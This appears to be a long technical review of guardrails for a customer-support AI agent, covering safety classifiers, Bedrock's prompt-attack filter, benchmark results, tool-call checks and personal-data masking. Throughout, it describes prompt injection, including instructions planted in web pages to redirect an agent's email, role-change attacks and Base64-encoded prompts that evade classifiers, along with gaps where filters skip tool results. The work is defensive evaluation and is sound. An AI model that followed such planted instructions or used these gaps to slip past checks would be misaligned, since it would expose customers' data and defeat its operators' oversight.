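OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) describes two limits of gpt-oss-safeguard. Classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled examples can still outperform it, so a dedicated classifier may be worth the effort for more complex risks. The model can also take a lot of time and computing power, which makes it hard to run on all of a platform's content. Internally, OpenAI uses smaller, faster classifiers to decide which content its Safety Reasoner model should assess, and in some cases runs Safety Reasoner in the background while the user continues. Filtering content with the smaller classifiers first saves time and computing power, but Safety Reasoner won't assess any violation they fail to pass on.

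OpenAI's headline accuracy figures understate how well its models apply any single policy. In an internal test, each item came with several policies, and an answer counted as correct only if the model got every one right. The larger model scored 46.3% and the smaller 43.6%, compared with 52.2% for Safety Reasoner and 43.2% for the general-purpose GPT-5 in its thinking mode. If each item had five policies and errors were independent, for example, 46.3% would correspond to about 86% accuracy on each policy. On ToxicChat, with a single short policy, the larger model had an F1 score of 79.3% and the smaller 79.9%.

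Mozilla's documentation page *gpt-oss-safeguard* notes that the model gives a verdict, not a calibrated probability. A developer who finds it too strict therefore has to reword the policy instead of raising a threshold. The model's reasoning is also not a dependable record of why it flagged something. OpenAI warns that the reasoning can contain made-up content, including language that doesn't reflect the policy the model was asked to apply. When Wu and colleagues compared the model's explanations for its verdicts on prompts with the passages that annotators had marked as evidence, the overlap score was only 10.7%. An explanation that paraphrases the message would also score low on that measure, so the figure probably exaggerates the problem.

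A customer's message might also manipulate the checking model. In one of OpenAI's tests, a user message tries to make the model output a phrase that its standing instructions forbid. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard passed 51% of the time, compared with 64% for the model it was built from. OpenAI ran the test with the model acting as a chatbot, and considers this weakness less important because end users aren't supposed to talk to the model directly. But a model that screens requests still processes messages written by attackers, so a similar test with the model working as a classifier would be more useful.

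Some newer models combine a fixed category list with a written policy. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter model that uses its built-in categories unless the developer supplies a policy. It can reason before answering or answer immediately. In NVIDIA's example, a user asks which dietary supplements might lower cholesterol. This request would be classed as unsafe under the default categories but safe under a custom policy that allows general health advice. Reasoning did not reliably help with custom policies. Across nine test areas, turning it on raised NVIDIA's own score in five, lowered it in three and left one unchanged. The score for game development rose from 0.72 to 0.83, but the score for film production fell from 0.86 to 0.73.

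### Bedrock's prompt-attack filter

The refund message is an attempt to override the developer's instructions, and some vendors sell a separate filter for such attempts. AWS's *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes a filter for jailbreaks, prompt injection (telling the model to ignore the developer's instructions) and prompt leakage (trying to extract those instructions or other confidential settings).

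The filter detects prompt leakage only in its Standard tier. AWS's examples of prompt injection are all messages typed by a user, such as one that tells a banking assistant to become a chef and explain how to bake a pizza. Attacks hidden in web pages arrive later, in tool results, which need to be checked at that point.

A developer's instructions to an agent often resemble an attack. "You are a banking assistant" from a developer has the same form as "You are a chemistry expert" from a user trying to change the agent's job. The application therefore has to wrap the user's text in special tags inside the prompt, so that the filter evaluates only that text.

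When an application calls a model on Bedrock through InvokeModel or its streaming version, the filter checks for prompt attacks only if the tags are present. A developer could therefore set the filter to its highest strength and still get no protection against prompt attacks. It would be sensible to send a known attack through the finished application and confirm that the filter blocks it.

The developer sets the filter's strength to none, low, medium or high, and chooses whether it blocks a flagged message or only reports it. AWS doesn't give an error rate for any of these strengths, so a developer has to test the filter to learn how many harmless messages "high" would block.

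### What TRACE found

Wu and colleagues, at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology and the oil company Aramco, published their benchmark in August 2026. They tested 18 guardrail models on 1,993 prompts in English and Chinese, 57% of them unsafe. The unsafe prompts came from S-Eval, a dataset that covers nine kinds of risk and ten kinds of attack, and the safe ones came from WildChat, a dataset of real conversations. Four reasoning models, including two modified to stop them refusing, then responded to the prompts. This produced 5,000 sets of a prompt, a reasoning trace (the model's working text) and a final response.

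The guardrails had an average F1 of 75.8% on prompts, 70.5% on responses and 66.3% on reasoning traces, so prompts were the easiest of the three to screen, at least on this data. The averages combine very different kinds of error, as these results for prompts show. "Encoded prompts" are those that the attacker disguised with Base64 or a simple cipher.

| Model | F1, all prompts | F1, encoded prompts | More common error |
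|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard-8B | 91.2% | 4.6% | About equal |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 87.0% | 15.2% | Missing unsafe prompts |
| WildGuard-7B | 86.4% | 0.0% | Missing unsafe prompts |
| Llama Guard 2 (8B) | 70.5% | 47.5% | Flagging safe prompts |
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 66.5% | 49.4% | Missing unsafe prompts |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 60.5% | 47.3% | Flagging safe prompts |

Llama Guard 2 and Llama Guard 4 come from the same company and have similar F1 scores, but they make opposite mistakes, so an operator who replaced the older version with the newer one would have a different problem to deal with. Both scores are poor. More than half of the prompts are unsafe, so a check that flagged every prompt would have an F1 of roughly 70%.

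The same effect probably explains why the weaker models seem to handle encoded prompts better. ShieldGemma's small and large versions have identical scores on them, as they would if both flagged every encoded prompt. PolyGuard-8B, the best model on prompts overall, recognised almost none of the encoded attacks.

Even PolyGuard's overall error rates would make it hard to use in a shop. It missed 9.6% of the unsafe prompts and flagged 9.1% of the safe ones. At those rates, if 1% of the shop's messages were harmful, only about 9% of the messages it flagged would actually be harmful.

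The ranking is tentative for several reasons. Three language models labelled the data by majority vote, and people intervened only when no model in the majority could quote a matching passage as evidence, so the scores partly measure agreement with other models. Alibaba's Octopus was trained on S-Eval, the source of the unsafe prompts. The safe and unsafe prompts also come from different datasets, so a guardrail could score well by recognising which dataset a prompt came from, as Fomin's detectors did. The opposite error patterns are more dependable than small differences in rank because they are large and appear on prompts, traces and responses.

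### Conflicting results for the same model

gpt-oss-safeguard-20b had an F1 of 87% on TRACE's prompts, but in a test by Harsh and colleagues, who work at the AI company Domyn, it missed 75% of the unsafe content and had the second-lowest recall of the models tested.

The data probably explains part of the gap. About 85% of their samples come from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of naturally occurring text. They labelled a sample as unsafe if an automatic toxicity scorer rated it above 0.5, so a rude sentence could count as unsafe even if it contained no request. The model caught only 9% of the profanity. But it also caught only 37% of the violent content, most of which came from other datasets, while WildGuard caught 97% of it. The policy text may also account for some of the gap, since the model's accuracy depends on the policy it is given. Both studies found that the model misses unsafe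 content more often than it flags safe content, but they report very different error rates.

Qwen3Guard-4B had the highest recall, catching 84% of the unsafe samples, but judging by its precision, it also flagged about 46% of the safe ones. Harsh and colleagues rank by recall because they consider missed harm worse than a false alarm. That may be right for a service used by children, but a shop would switch off a guardrail that blocked nearly half of its ordinary customers' messages. The safe samples all came from RealToxicityPrompts, so ordinary shop messages would probably cause fewer false alarms.

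The result also depends on how the label "controversial" is counted. Qwen3Guard outputs "safe", "unsafe" or "controversial", and the study counted "controversial" as unsafe. Counting that label as safe would cut Qwen3Guard's recall from 84% to 47% and move the model from first place to tenth.

### Speed and over-refusal

The benchmark that Artificial Analysis ran in partnership with NVIDIA measured each model's F1 score, how long it took, and how often it blocked safe requests, which the firm calls over-refusal.

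To measure speed, the firm sent 450 of the prompts to each model one at a time and recorded the full response time. It ran every model on its own B200-class processors except OpenAI's moderation service, which is available only over the internet, so that service's times aren't directly comparable with the rest. Sending one request at a time gives a clean comparison of the models, but it doesn't show how long customers would wait when hundreds write at once.

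Some models caught more harm but also blocked more harmless requests (over-refusal), while others did the reverse, and the firm concluded that no single guardrail is best. It suggests stricter models for clinical tools and child safety, and more permissive ones for social platforms and consumer chat. The kettle shop needs a mix of strictness and permissiveness, because wrongly blocking a question about limescale does little harm, while disclosing a home address could be serious.

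The comparison is less straightforward for models that read a policy. Artificial Analysis wrote one broad policy for gpt-oss-safeguard and used it unchanged on all three datasets, although the datasets define harm differently. The comparison therefore doesn't test the model's main advantage, that a developer can write a policy for the task at hand.

### What the input check misses

Most tests score the input check and the output check separately. Chang and colleagues, at the CISPA research centre in Germany, measured what happens when one follows the other. They collected jailbreak prompts that had actually worked on ChatGLM3-6B, an older model with weak protection, and asked how many got past each input check. They then counted how many of those misses the matching output check caught. Converted to 1,000 successful jailbreaks, the results were:

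| System | Missed by input check | Then caught by output check | Got through both |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 562 | 17 | 545 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 408 | 56 | 352 |
| GuardrailAgent | 137 | 22 | 115 |

The output checks caught only 3% to 16% of what the input checks had missed. AutoDefense, which checks only outputs, caught 47.3% of all the successful jailbreaks. The comparison is rough because AutoDefense is a different product, but it fits the pattern in Yang's tests, where a second check did much worse on the first check's misses than on the full set. These figures suggest that an output check does little to make up for a weak input check.

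The researchers' own system, GuardrailAgent, first compares a message with its library of stored attacks, then uses a language model to compare it with summaries of 30 papers on jailbreak methods. If the output check catches an attack that the input check missed, the system adds that prompt to the library. Starting from an empty library, it went from detecting 3% of attacks to detecting 80% after about 90 attack prompts. However, it can learn only from the missed attacks that its output check catches, which were about one in six of the misses in the table above.

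The input check takes 6.8 seconds on average, a long wait for a customer before the agent starts, and costs about $0.006 per message. It wrongly flagged 1.6% of 1,000 harmless prompts, compared with 2.2% for OpenAI Moderation and 0.1% for Llama Guard 4. Those prompts were mostly easy, such as a request for help with an email to a professor, so all three rates could be higher on real traffic.

GuardrailAgent also had an advantage because its library included prompts from some of the attack families used in the test. It detected every example of two well-known role-play jailbreaks, but only 70% to 77% of the attacks from PAIR, a method that keeps rewriting a prompt until it works. A score on a fixed set of attacks overstates how well a guardrail will work against people who adapt to it.

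### How strong the evidence is

The most dependable evidence here is documented behaviour, such as which text Bedrock's filter reads and what gpt-oss-safeguard returns for a given policy.

The scores from OpenAI, NVIDIA and Airbnb are developer measurements. Outsiders can repeat OpenAI's ToxicChat test, but not the multi-policy test, which uses internal data. The score GuardrailAgent reports for its own system is also a developer measurement. Its figures for Llama Guard 4 and OpenAI Moderation are closer to outside measurements, although they come from researchers with a rival system to promote.

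TRACE, the Artificial Analysis benchmark and the study by Harsh and colleagues are outside measurements. They give good reason to believe that guardrail models differ widely in which mistakes they make. They are a much weaker guide to which model to buy, because gpt-oss-safeguard did well in one study and came near the bottom in another.

There is almost no evidence of how input guardrails perform in live use. Airbnb's classifier runs in a live product, but the published comparison uses a held-out dataset. A shop choosing an input guardrail would learn more from testing candidates on a few thousand of its own customers' messages, labelled by its support staff, than from any public ranking.

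## Checks on tool calls and tool results

In the kettle run, a developer who checks only the first message and the last reply misses the six crossings between them, including the one that sends the email. A longer run leaves more crossings unchecked, and an agent that makes 40 tool calls would leave 80.

Some products check only the user's input and the final answer unless the developer adds more checks. According to AWS's *Securing Amazon Bedrock Agents*, agents on AWS's managed service need protection from planted instructions at four points: user input, tool input, tool output and the final answer. A guardrail attached to one of these agents covers only the first and last. In OpenAI's toolkit, input guardrails run only for the first agent in a workflow and output guardrails only for the last. If the shop divided the work among three agents, the middle one would have neither, even if it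 read customer records.

### AWS's four gaps and three checkpoints

AWS's post on adding checks to the Strands toolkit lists four gaps that remain when a guardrail covers only a model's prompts and responses:

1. Nothing checks a tool's arguments between the model's decision and the tool's execution. The support agent could put the customer's address into a web search.
2. Outside content can influence the agent before a guardrail on the model evaluates it. A web page about kettles could contain an instruction to email the customer's record to a stranger.
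3. The agent may treat misleading content as authoritative. A fake recall notice could lead it to tell the customer to throw away a safe kettle.
4. In a system with several agents, one agent can pass bad content to the next, and guardrails on each model don't inspect data that moves between agents through tools.

AWS proposes three checkpoints to close these gaps. The sample code implements them as hooks, functions that the toolkit calls at fixed points in the agent's loop.

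| Checkpoint | When the hook runs | What it checks in the kettle run |
|---|---|---|
| Inbound data validation | Before the agent starts | The customer's message (crossing 1) |
| Tool interaction supervision | Before each tool call | The search query, the order number and the email (2, 4, 6) |
| Outbound data validation | After each tool call | The web text, the customer record and the confirmation (3, 5, 7) |

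AWS suggests a full guardrail for incoming messages and a lighter check for tool arguments, such as pattern matching or format validation. For results from outside sources, it recommends checking mainly for unwanted content.

The checkpoints don't fully close the third gap. A fake recall notice can be polite and contain neither personal data nor instructions, so nothing in it would trigger a content filter. The hooks also don't check the final reply at crossing 8. AWS expects a guardrail on the model to do that, but the sample code doesn't attach one.

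### What the sample code misses

At each checkpoint, the code sends text to ApplyGuardrail, an AWS interface that runs a guardrail's checks without running a model. If the guardrail intervenes, the code blocks the message, call or result.

Before a tool call, the code checks only the arguments that are plain strings. If the email tool takes its recipients as a list, the code skips them, although they are the most important thing to check. The code also skips any part of a tool result that isn't text, such as an image.

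The code blocks content that the guardrail was only set to mask. According to AWS's *Use the ApplyGuardrail API in your application* (2026), the service reports an intervention both when it masks a name and when it blocks a message. If the shop set its guardrail to mask email addresses, the code would replace the whole customer record with an error message. It would also cancel the email to the customer, because the recipient's address is personal data.

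A developer can assign different guardrails to different tools by name. AWS's example lists only the web search and the customer lookup, so an email tool added later would have no check until somebody listed it. Each guardrail also checks the customer's message, because the code for that check ignores tool names. A strict rule about personal data in web searches could therefore block a customer who types their own email address. These faults are easy to fix once a developer notices them.

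### Whether the prompt-attack filter runs on tool results

A more serious fault may be that the sample submits tool results to ApplyGuardrail as OUTPUT, because Bedrock's prompt-attack filter may not run on text with that label. If it doesn't, the code would check a web page for insults and personal data but not for a planted instruction that could redirect the email.

Most of the documentation suggests that the filter doesn't run. AWS defines prompt attacks as user prompts, and its sample configuration for the filter has a strength setting for input but none for output. In ApplyGuardrail, AWS reserves INPUT for content from a user and OUTPUT for model output. Redpanda, whose guardrails run on Bedrock's, lists prompt-attack detection as input-only in its *Guardrail Policy Reference*.

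Two details suggest that the prompt-attack filter does run on OUTPUT. The general settings in AWS's *GuardrailContentFilterConfig* require an output strength for every type of content filter, including prompt attacks. The console instructions for the prompt-attack filter also mention separate levels for prompts and responses. Both may be wording that AWS shares across its filters. The filter probably does not run on OUTPUT, but AWS doesn't say so outright. A developer could find out in minutes by submitting the same known attack once as INPUT and once as OUTPUT.

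AWS's security guidance conflicts with its sample code if the filter checks only input. AWS's *AGENTSEC08-BP01 Multi-layer input validation and prompt injection defense* recommends prompt-attack detection on all retrieved content before it enters the agent's context, and lists unchecked tool outputs among common mistakes. To follow that advice, the shop would have to submit web results as INPUT. That could skip rules the shop had set only for output, so it is safest to check each result under both labels, which takes a second call.

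A guardrail on the model might also catch the planted instruction, since the web text is part of the prompt at the next model call. But if the developer has tagged only the customer's words for checking, the prompt-attack filter will skip the web text there too.

### Tools that OpenAI's guardrails skip

OpenAI's tool guardrails cover the function tools that a developer defines, but not hosted tools. They also don't cover three built-in tools that run locally: computerTool, which operates a computer; shellTool, which runs shell commands; and applyPatchTool, which edits files.

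The built-in tools can do more damage than most function tools. A shell command, for example, might delete a folder or upload it somewhere, while an order-lookup function can only look up orders. A developer who needs a guardrail on shell commands could write a function tool that runs them, so that the guardrail checks each command first. Otherwise the developer has to rely on a sandbox, permissions or human approval.

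Even on a covered tool, the check catches only what the developer's code looks for. OpenAI's example searches one argument, "text", for the characters "sk-", which appear at the start of some secret keys. It would miss a password, or the same key in another argument.

### InvokeGuardrailChecks and its scores

In June 2026 AWS released InvokeGuardrailChecks, an interface for checking individual steps of an agent's work. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows* (2026), an agent often takes dozens of steps for one request, and each step carries a different risk. The developer therefore selects filters for harmful content, prompt attacks and personal data separately for each step. The application can call the interface before a tool runs or after the tool returns a result, according to AWS's *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application*.

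The interface is detect-only, so it returns scores and leaves any blocking to the application. Each score is 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1. For personal data, the score is the model's confidence that it has found, say, an email address. For harmful content and prompt attacks, it measures severity, according to AWS's *Safeguard your agentic AI applications with the Amazon Bedrock Guardrails InvokeGuardrailChecks API*. A score of 0.8 for a prompt attack therefore doesn't mean an 80% chance that the text is an attack.

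Because prompt-attack detection is a separate check here, a developer can request it for a web page without running the other filters. The labelling problem remains, because AWS's *Concepts* allows three labels for the origin of a text (system, user and assistant), and none of them describes a tool result. AWS labels tool output "user" in one code example and "assistant" in another, and neither example checks it for prompt attacks. The second example, which covers a whole agent loop, also has no check before a tool call, so the support agent's email would be sent unchecked.

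### Turning scores into rules in AgentCore Policy

A day after that release, AWS announced a way to turn these scores into allow-or-deny rules. AgentCore Policy controls which actions an agent may take, using a gateway between the agent and its tools. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026), the gateway evaluates the rules outside the agent's code, on both tool inputs and outputs. The rules therefore still apply even if a planted instruction leads the model to request a forbidden call.

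Developers write the rules in Cedar, an open-source language for permissions. In one AWS example, a rule permits a particular user to process refunds of less than $500. Cedar denies any request that no rule permits, and a rule that forbids a request overrides one that permits it. With the new option, a rule can also forbid a request if, for example, its score for violent content is above 0.2.

The two kinds of rule look similar, but a rule that checks a score is less reliable than one that checks whether a refund is below $500, because the score comes from a model that makes mistakes. Jinno (2026), in *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies*, found that a rule against violent content blocked an English threat every time but blocked the same Japanese threat in only three of four attempts. Jinno sent these threats to a model rather than to a tool. Four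 attempts are too few to estimate an error rate, but they show that a rule with a fixed threshold can produce different results for the same request.

AWS offers a mode that logs each decision without enforcing it, so a shop can test a threshold before relying on it. According to AWS, the rules apply only to tool traffic that goes through the gateway, so they would not cover an email tool connected directly to the agent.

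Ordinary Cedar rules also apply to each request separately, so they can't express a restriction such as "no web searches after the agent has read a customer record", which would keep the customer's address out of later searches. AWS's *Temporal policies* describes a newer option, rules written in a language called Dogwood, which can take into account earlier events in the session. According to InfoQ (2026), these rules can take longer to evaluate as the record of the session grows. Cedar's tools for analysing a set of rules by formal logic also don't work on them.

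### RAIL Guard's comparison of text and tool-call checks

A check on the tool call itself ought to catch more than a check on the text the model writes around it. Verma, Prasun and Kumar (2026), in *RAIL Guard*, tested this with their company's own product. They wrote 400 scenarios about payments, health records, email, files and system administration, and three annotators agreed on which were safe. Four models then ran every scenario under four conditions, for 1,600 runs per condition:

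- no guardrail
- a check on the model's text only, which could stop the tool from running
- a check on the proposed tool call, including its arguments, the user's request and the agent's reasoning
- the same tool-call check, with feedback that let the agent revise its plan

The table gives the rate at which the agents executed unsafe tool calls.

| Condition | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.3 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Average |
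|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 8.0% | 16.8% | 8.0% | 9.6% | 10.6% |
| Text only | 7.2% | 14.0% | 2.4% | 8.8% | 8.1% |
| Tool call | 5.2% | 13.2% | 6.8% | 5.6% | 7.7% |
| Tool call, then revision | 4.4% | 14.0% | 6.0% | 4.0% | 7.1% |

Checking the tool call worked only slightly better than checking the text. The percentages correspond to whole numbers of runs if each model had 250 unsafe scenarios, or 1,000 in all. On that assumption, agents made 81 unsafe calls with the text check and 77 with the tool-call check. If the two checks were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 74% of the time.

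The results behind this average vary widely between models. The tool-call check did better for GPT-5.2 and Gemini, but the text check did much better for Claude. Verma and colleagues suggest that when Claude refuses in its text, it usually doesn't make the call either, so its text is a useful signal. Anyone who changes an agent's model may therefore need to change its guardrail.

The paper's headline result, a 33% reduction in unsafe calls, was measured with revision. Without revision, the tool-call check reduced unsafe calls by 27%, so nearly three quarters of them still went ahead. The reduction was especially small in system administration, where the unsafe rate fell only from 21.5% to 16.5% even with revision.

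The tool-call check wrongly flagged 2.2% of cases, and the paper reports that it did not reduce task completion. The second result is uncertain because the paper gives the completion rate as about 71% in its text but 34–38% in a figure caption.

### How LeanGuard admits a call

RAIL Guard uses a model to judge whether a call looks safe. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, November 2026) instead allows a call only if it satisfies a written policy that people have reviewed. The system uses Lean, a programming language in which a computer can also check mathematical proofs.

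When the agent proposes a call, LeanGuard intercepts it and collects the relevant facts from the shop's own systems and from its record of earlier events. Text in a tool result never counts as evidence, so a statement on a web page that the customer has approved a refund does not affect the decision.

The policy contains permits, requirements and forbids, and the decision combines them:

allow = at least one permit holds, and every requirement holds, and no forbid applies, and no rule ended in an error

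For the kettle email, a permit could cover return instructions. Two requirements could be that the recipient matches the address on order 4417 and that the agent has already looked up that order. A forbid could block a second email about the same return. If the customer record had no email address, the comparison would fail with an error and LeanGuard would deny the call.

Like Dogwood, LeanGuard can refer to past events. It also records each admitted call before the tool runs, so if a refund request times out, the agent can't send it again while the first one might still succeed.

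Sankar and colleagues proved that, for every policy, any call LeanGuard allows satisfies the policy's formal meaning, which they defined separately from the code that makes the decision. Lean checks the proof once, when the developer builds the policy, so the agent doesn't wait for a new proof at each step.

The guarantee depends on several assumptions that the proof doesn't cover:

- The policy is right. In the experiments, an AI tool drafted the rules and people corrected them. A mistake in a rule would pass every proof.
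- The software that collects the facts reports them accurately.
- Every tool call that matters passes through LeanGuard.
- The record of a customer's consent is correct. In the experiments, a model stood in for the customer's confirmation screen, and it sometimes recorded consent wrongly.

### What LeanGuard stopped and what it cost

The team first tested LeanGuard on τ²-bench, in which agents serve simulated customers of a shop, an airline and a telecom company. Without a guardrail, five Qwen models made at least 33 calls that violated the policy. With LeanGuard they made none, but that result was almost guaranteed, because LeanGuard blocks calls using the same policy that defines a violation.

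A separate, more informative test used a language model to judge whether each conversation included a tool call that broke the benchmark's full written policy, including parts the team had not turned into formal rules. The judge flagged 9.7% of conversations without LeanGuard and 6.5% with it. Some of the remaining cases were the judge's errors, and others broke rules that the formal policy didn't contain.

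An agent that learns why a call failed can sometimes correct it. Agents completed 72.7% of tasks without a guardrail, 70.9% when LeanGuard gave a reason for each denial, and 68.9% when it gave no reason. The difference between 72.7% and 70.9% is small enough to be due to chance.

The team's second benchmark, DTap, includes attacks. LeanGuard cut the success rate of direct prompt injection from 57.9% to 5.9%, and of indirect injection from 22.3% to 3.8%. However, agents also completed fewer ordinary tasks, with the share falling from 53.1% to 12.5%. The team had given the agents permission to read data but not to change anything, so LeanGuard blocked legitimate changes along with the attacks.

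Telecom was the exception, because its ordinary tasks rarely required changes. Task completion there stayed at about 75%, while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%. The kettle shop's agent has to send emails, so the telecom result is a poor guide to how it would perform. A better test would let agents make legitimate changes and measure how many attacks then succeed.

LeanGuard also can't stop harm caused by the wording of a reply. In customer service and travel, such attacks succeeded in 30.2% of runs with LeanGuard and 41.0% of runs without it.

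### Grading the evidence

The tools that OpenAI's guardrails cover and the output of InvokeGuardrailChecks are documented. The faults in AWS's sample are visible in its code. The claim that the prompt-attack filter skips text labelled OUTPUT is less certain because it is inferred from several documents, and a direct test could disprove it.

The experiments on RAIL Guard and LeanGuard were run by their own developers. Verma and colleagues have published their scenarios and scores, so others can check the unsafe rates and the conflicting completion figures. LeanGuard's proof is stronger evidence than any measurement, but only about whether the software applies a policy correctly.

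Jinno's trial is an outside measurement, though a very small one. AWS's announcements of its filters on tool arguments and tool results include no error rates. There is also no field evidence here on how many harmful tool calls any of these checks stop or how many legitimate ones they block.

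## Output sanitisation: removing or neutralising unsafe content

LeanGuard can block a forbidden refund but not harmful wording in the agent's reply. Output sanitisation handles unsafe content in the reply itself. It involves three different jobs, and a tool for one doesn't do the other two. For example, the support agent's reply might insult the customer, quote a neighbour's email address and include code that would run in the customer's browser. A content filter can withhold the insult, a masking tool can remove the address, and the chat window's software can turn the code into plain text.

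### Filtering harmful text

A content filter scores a reply against categories such as violence, hate and insults. In one sample result from AWS's *Example configurations, results, and scores*, a text scores 0.8 for violence and 0.2 for hate. A threshold of 0.6 would flag this text only for violence, and lowering the threshold to 0.2 would flag it for hate as well.

The result doesn't show which words caused a score, so the application can't cut out the offending phrase. It can withhold the reply or ask the model for another one.

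An agent that checks its inputs still needs an output filter, because an ordinary question can produce an unacceptable answer. For example, a customer might ask what other buyers think of a kettle, and the agent might quote an abusive review.

### How masking works

Masking removes only parts of a reply, so the rest can still go out. For example, if an agent writes "Refund to account 9104417725, receipt to ana@example.com", masking could remove just the account number and email address.

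The tool first has to find the personal data. According to *Hardening x402* (2026), Presidio, an open-source tool originally from Microsoft, matches text patterns to find items with a fixed structure, such as email addresses and card numbers, and uses a trained language-processing model to find names. OpenAI's guardrails toolkit may use Presidio, though OpenAI says it neither develops nor verifies Presidio.

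Next, the tool scores each finding. AWS's InvokeGuardrailChecks interface returns a type, a confidence score, and the positions where the item begins and ends. For the refund sentence, the result might look like this, counting characters from zero and assuming that "end" means the position just after the last character:

| Type | Confidence | Begin | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| US_BANK_ACCOUNT_NUMBER | 0.6 | 18 | 28 |
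| EMAIL | 1.0 | 41 | 56 |

The account number has a lower score in this example because ten digits could also be a phone number. An application with a threshold of 0.8 would mask the email address and leave the account number in the reply. Thresholds don't transfer between tools, because Presidio's scores are weights its developers assigned. A pattern match in Presidio scores 0.85 or 1.0, depending on whether the number passes a checksum (a test for typing errors).

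Finally, the application replaces the characters, and it should start with the last item. If it replaced the account number first, the longer tag would push the email address 14 characters to the right. The application would then overwrite the wrong characters and leave "na@example.com" in the reply. Replacing the email address first produces "Refund to account {US_BANK_ACCOUNT_NUMBER}, receipt to {EMAIL}."

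AWS returns at most 1,000 findings per check and sets a "truncated" flag if there are more. If the agent produced a list of 1,400 email addresses and the application ignored the flag, 400 addresses would stay visible. AWS recommends checking long texts in smaller segments. The segments should overlap so that an address cut off at the end of one appears whole in the next.

Bedrock also has a filter that replaces sensitive information itself, described in AWS's *Remove PII from conversations by using sensitive information filters*. The filter covers personally identifiable information (PII), passwords and AWS access keys, and developers can add their own patterns, such as a booking number. However, if the developer has turned on logging of model calls, the log keeps the original request. The filter's diagnostic output also contains each original value so that the application can use it, which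 means anyone with access to the log or this output can read the information that was masked in the conversation.

### Measured recall and false alarms

*A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset* (2026) gives a recall of about 0.95 as the practical standard for removing identifiers from clinical notes. AWS's documentation for the Bedrock filter gives no recall or false positive rate, so customers cannot tell from it whether the filter meets that standard.

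*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026), a study by outside researchers, tested four similar detectors on 1,773 hand-annotated scanned documents. Presidio found US Social Security numbers in 97% of the documents that contained one, Google's DLP in 93%, Amazon Comprehend in 77% and Microsoft Azure's language service in 70%. Comprehend is a separate AWS service, so its score may not apply to the Bedrock filter. The documents came from old tobacco litigation, and the test did not measure false alarms.

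Presidio did far worse in a broader test. *REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) tested five detectors on 1,000 artificial records in 25 languages, with 51 types of personal data. Presidio found only 23% of the details that appeared in full. It found 2% of partial ones, such as "J. Smith", compared with 78% for GPT-4.1 and 84% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The two studies' results are compatible because a Social Security number has a fixed format that a pattern can match, while many of the 51 types have no fixed format. Presidio also found only 7% of "obfuscated" details, but that matters less because this group includes text that is already masked, such as "[NAME]".

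Results for a single tool also vary by type of personal data. In *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* (2026), Presidio found every email address in two datasets without a false alarm. For locations, its precision and recall were both between 0.52 and 0.62.

Hsu and Berlin (2026), who work at Cisco, compared four detectors, including their own, in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*. To control for false alarms, they set each detector's threshold for each type of data so that it wrongly flagged at most 0.1% of 100,000 real chatbot conversations. They then measured recall on AI4Privacy, an artificial dataset in eight languages. The first figure in each cell uses Cisco's definition of personal data, and the second uses the dataset's original labels.

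| Type of data | Cisco | NVIDIA GLiNER | Fastino GLiNER2 | OpenAI Privacy Filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | 99.9% / 100% | 98.3% / 98.3% | 98.2% / 98.3% | 99.0% / 99.0% |
| Phone number | 90.4% / 79.7% | 80.8% / 74.3% | 93.5% / 88.6% | 94.8% / 95.3% |
| Credit card number | 97.6% / 95.5% | 68.5% / 57.3% | 56.8% / 41.6% | Not compared |
| Social Security number | 92.3% / 23.7% | 49.4% / 12.6% | Not compared | Not compared |

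Cisco's recall for Social Security numbers is 92.3% under its own definition, but the same detector output scores 23.7% against the original labels, which include many bare strings of characters. For example, the original labels count "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!" as containing a passport number. Cisco's definition excludes it because nothing in the sentence suggests a passport, though a cautious operator might want to mask the string anyway. When two language models reviewed a sample of such exclusions, they agreed with Cisco about 70% of the time.

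Cisco's detector had the highest recall in 11 of 14 comparisons under Cisco's labels and in 9 of 14 under the original labels. Cisco ran this test itself, but its detector's lead under labels Cisco didn't write makes the result more convincing. The 0.1% false-alarm limit applies to each type of data separately, so an operator who masks all 12 types that the detector covers could see false alarms in up to 1.2% of conversations.

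### Formats and contexts that detectors miss

A detector often needs nearby words to recognise a number. In the scanned documents, detectors missed Social Security numbers whose label was in a column heading far above, and unlabelled numbers in brackets after a name. An agent's reply could cause the same problem if it presented customer records as a table. AWS advises developers to give its filter plenty of context rather than single words or short phrases.

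Detectors can also easily miss personal data inside web addresses. *Adaptive PII Mitigation Framework for Large Language Models* (2025), which presents a rival detector, reports that Amazon Comprehend missed email addresses within hyperlinks. In Cisco's tests on a second dataset, the two GLiNER detectors found only 72% and 65% of IP addresses (the numbers that identify devices on a network), mostly because they missed those inside web addresses.

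A detector can also find an item but assign it the wrong type. Fastino's detector labelled one German customer's card number as a phone number. If the shop masks card numbers but allows phone numbers, the reply would include that card number.

Output checks can also miss unsafe content when a reply is streamed, meaning that the chat window shows it while the model is still writing, as many do. If a check reads each chunk separately, "ana@exam" and "ple.com" may both pass, and the customer's screen will join them into a complete email address. By default, Bedrock holds back one or more chunks and checks them before sending them on, according to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* (2026). Bifrost, a gateway that can apply Bedrock's guardrails, collects the whole reply before checking it. This avoids checking split text, but the customer has to wait for the full answer.

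A developer could compromise by always holding back the last 50 characters or so, which is enough for most email addresses and account numbers but not for a number whose label came several lines earlier. A system that sends text before checking it can report a leak but can't mask it.

### People identified without a listed type

Suppose the agent tells a customer, "The retired judge who runs the bakery in your village had the same fault, and we gave her a full refund." The sentence contains no name, email address or account number, but everyone in the village would know who the judge is.

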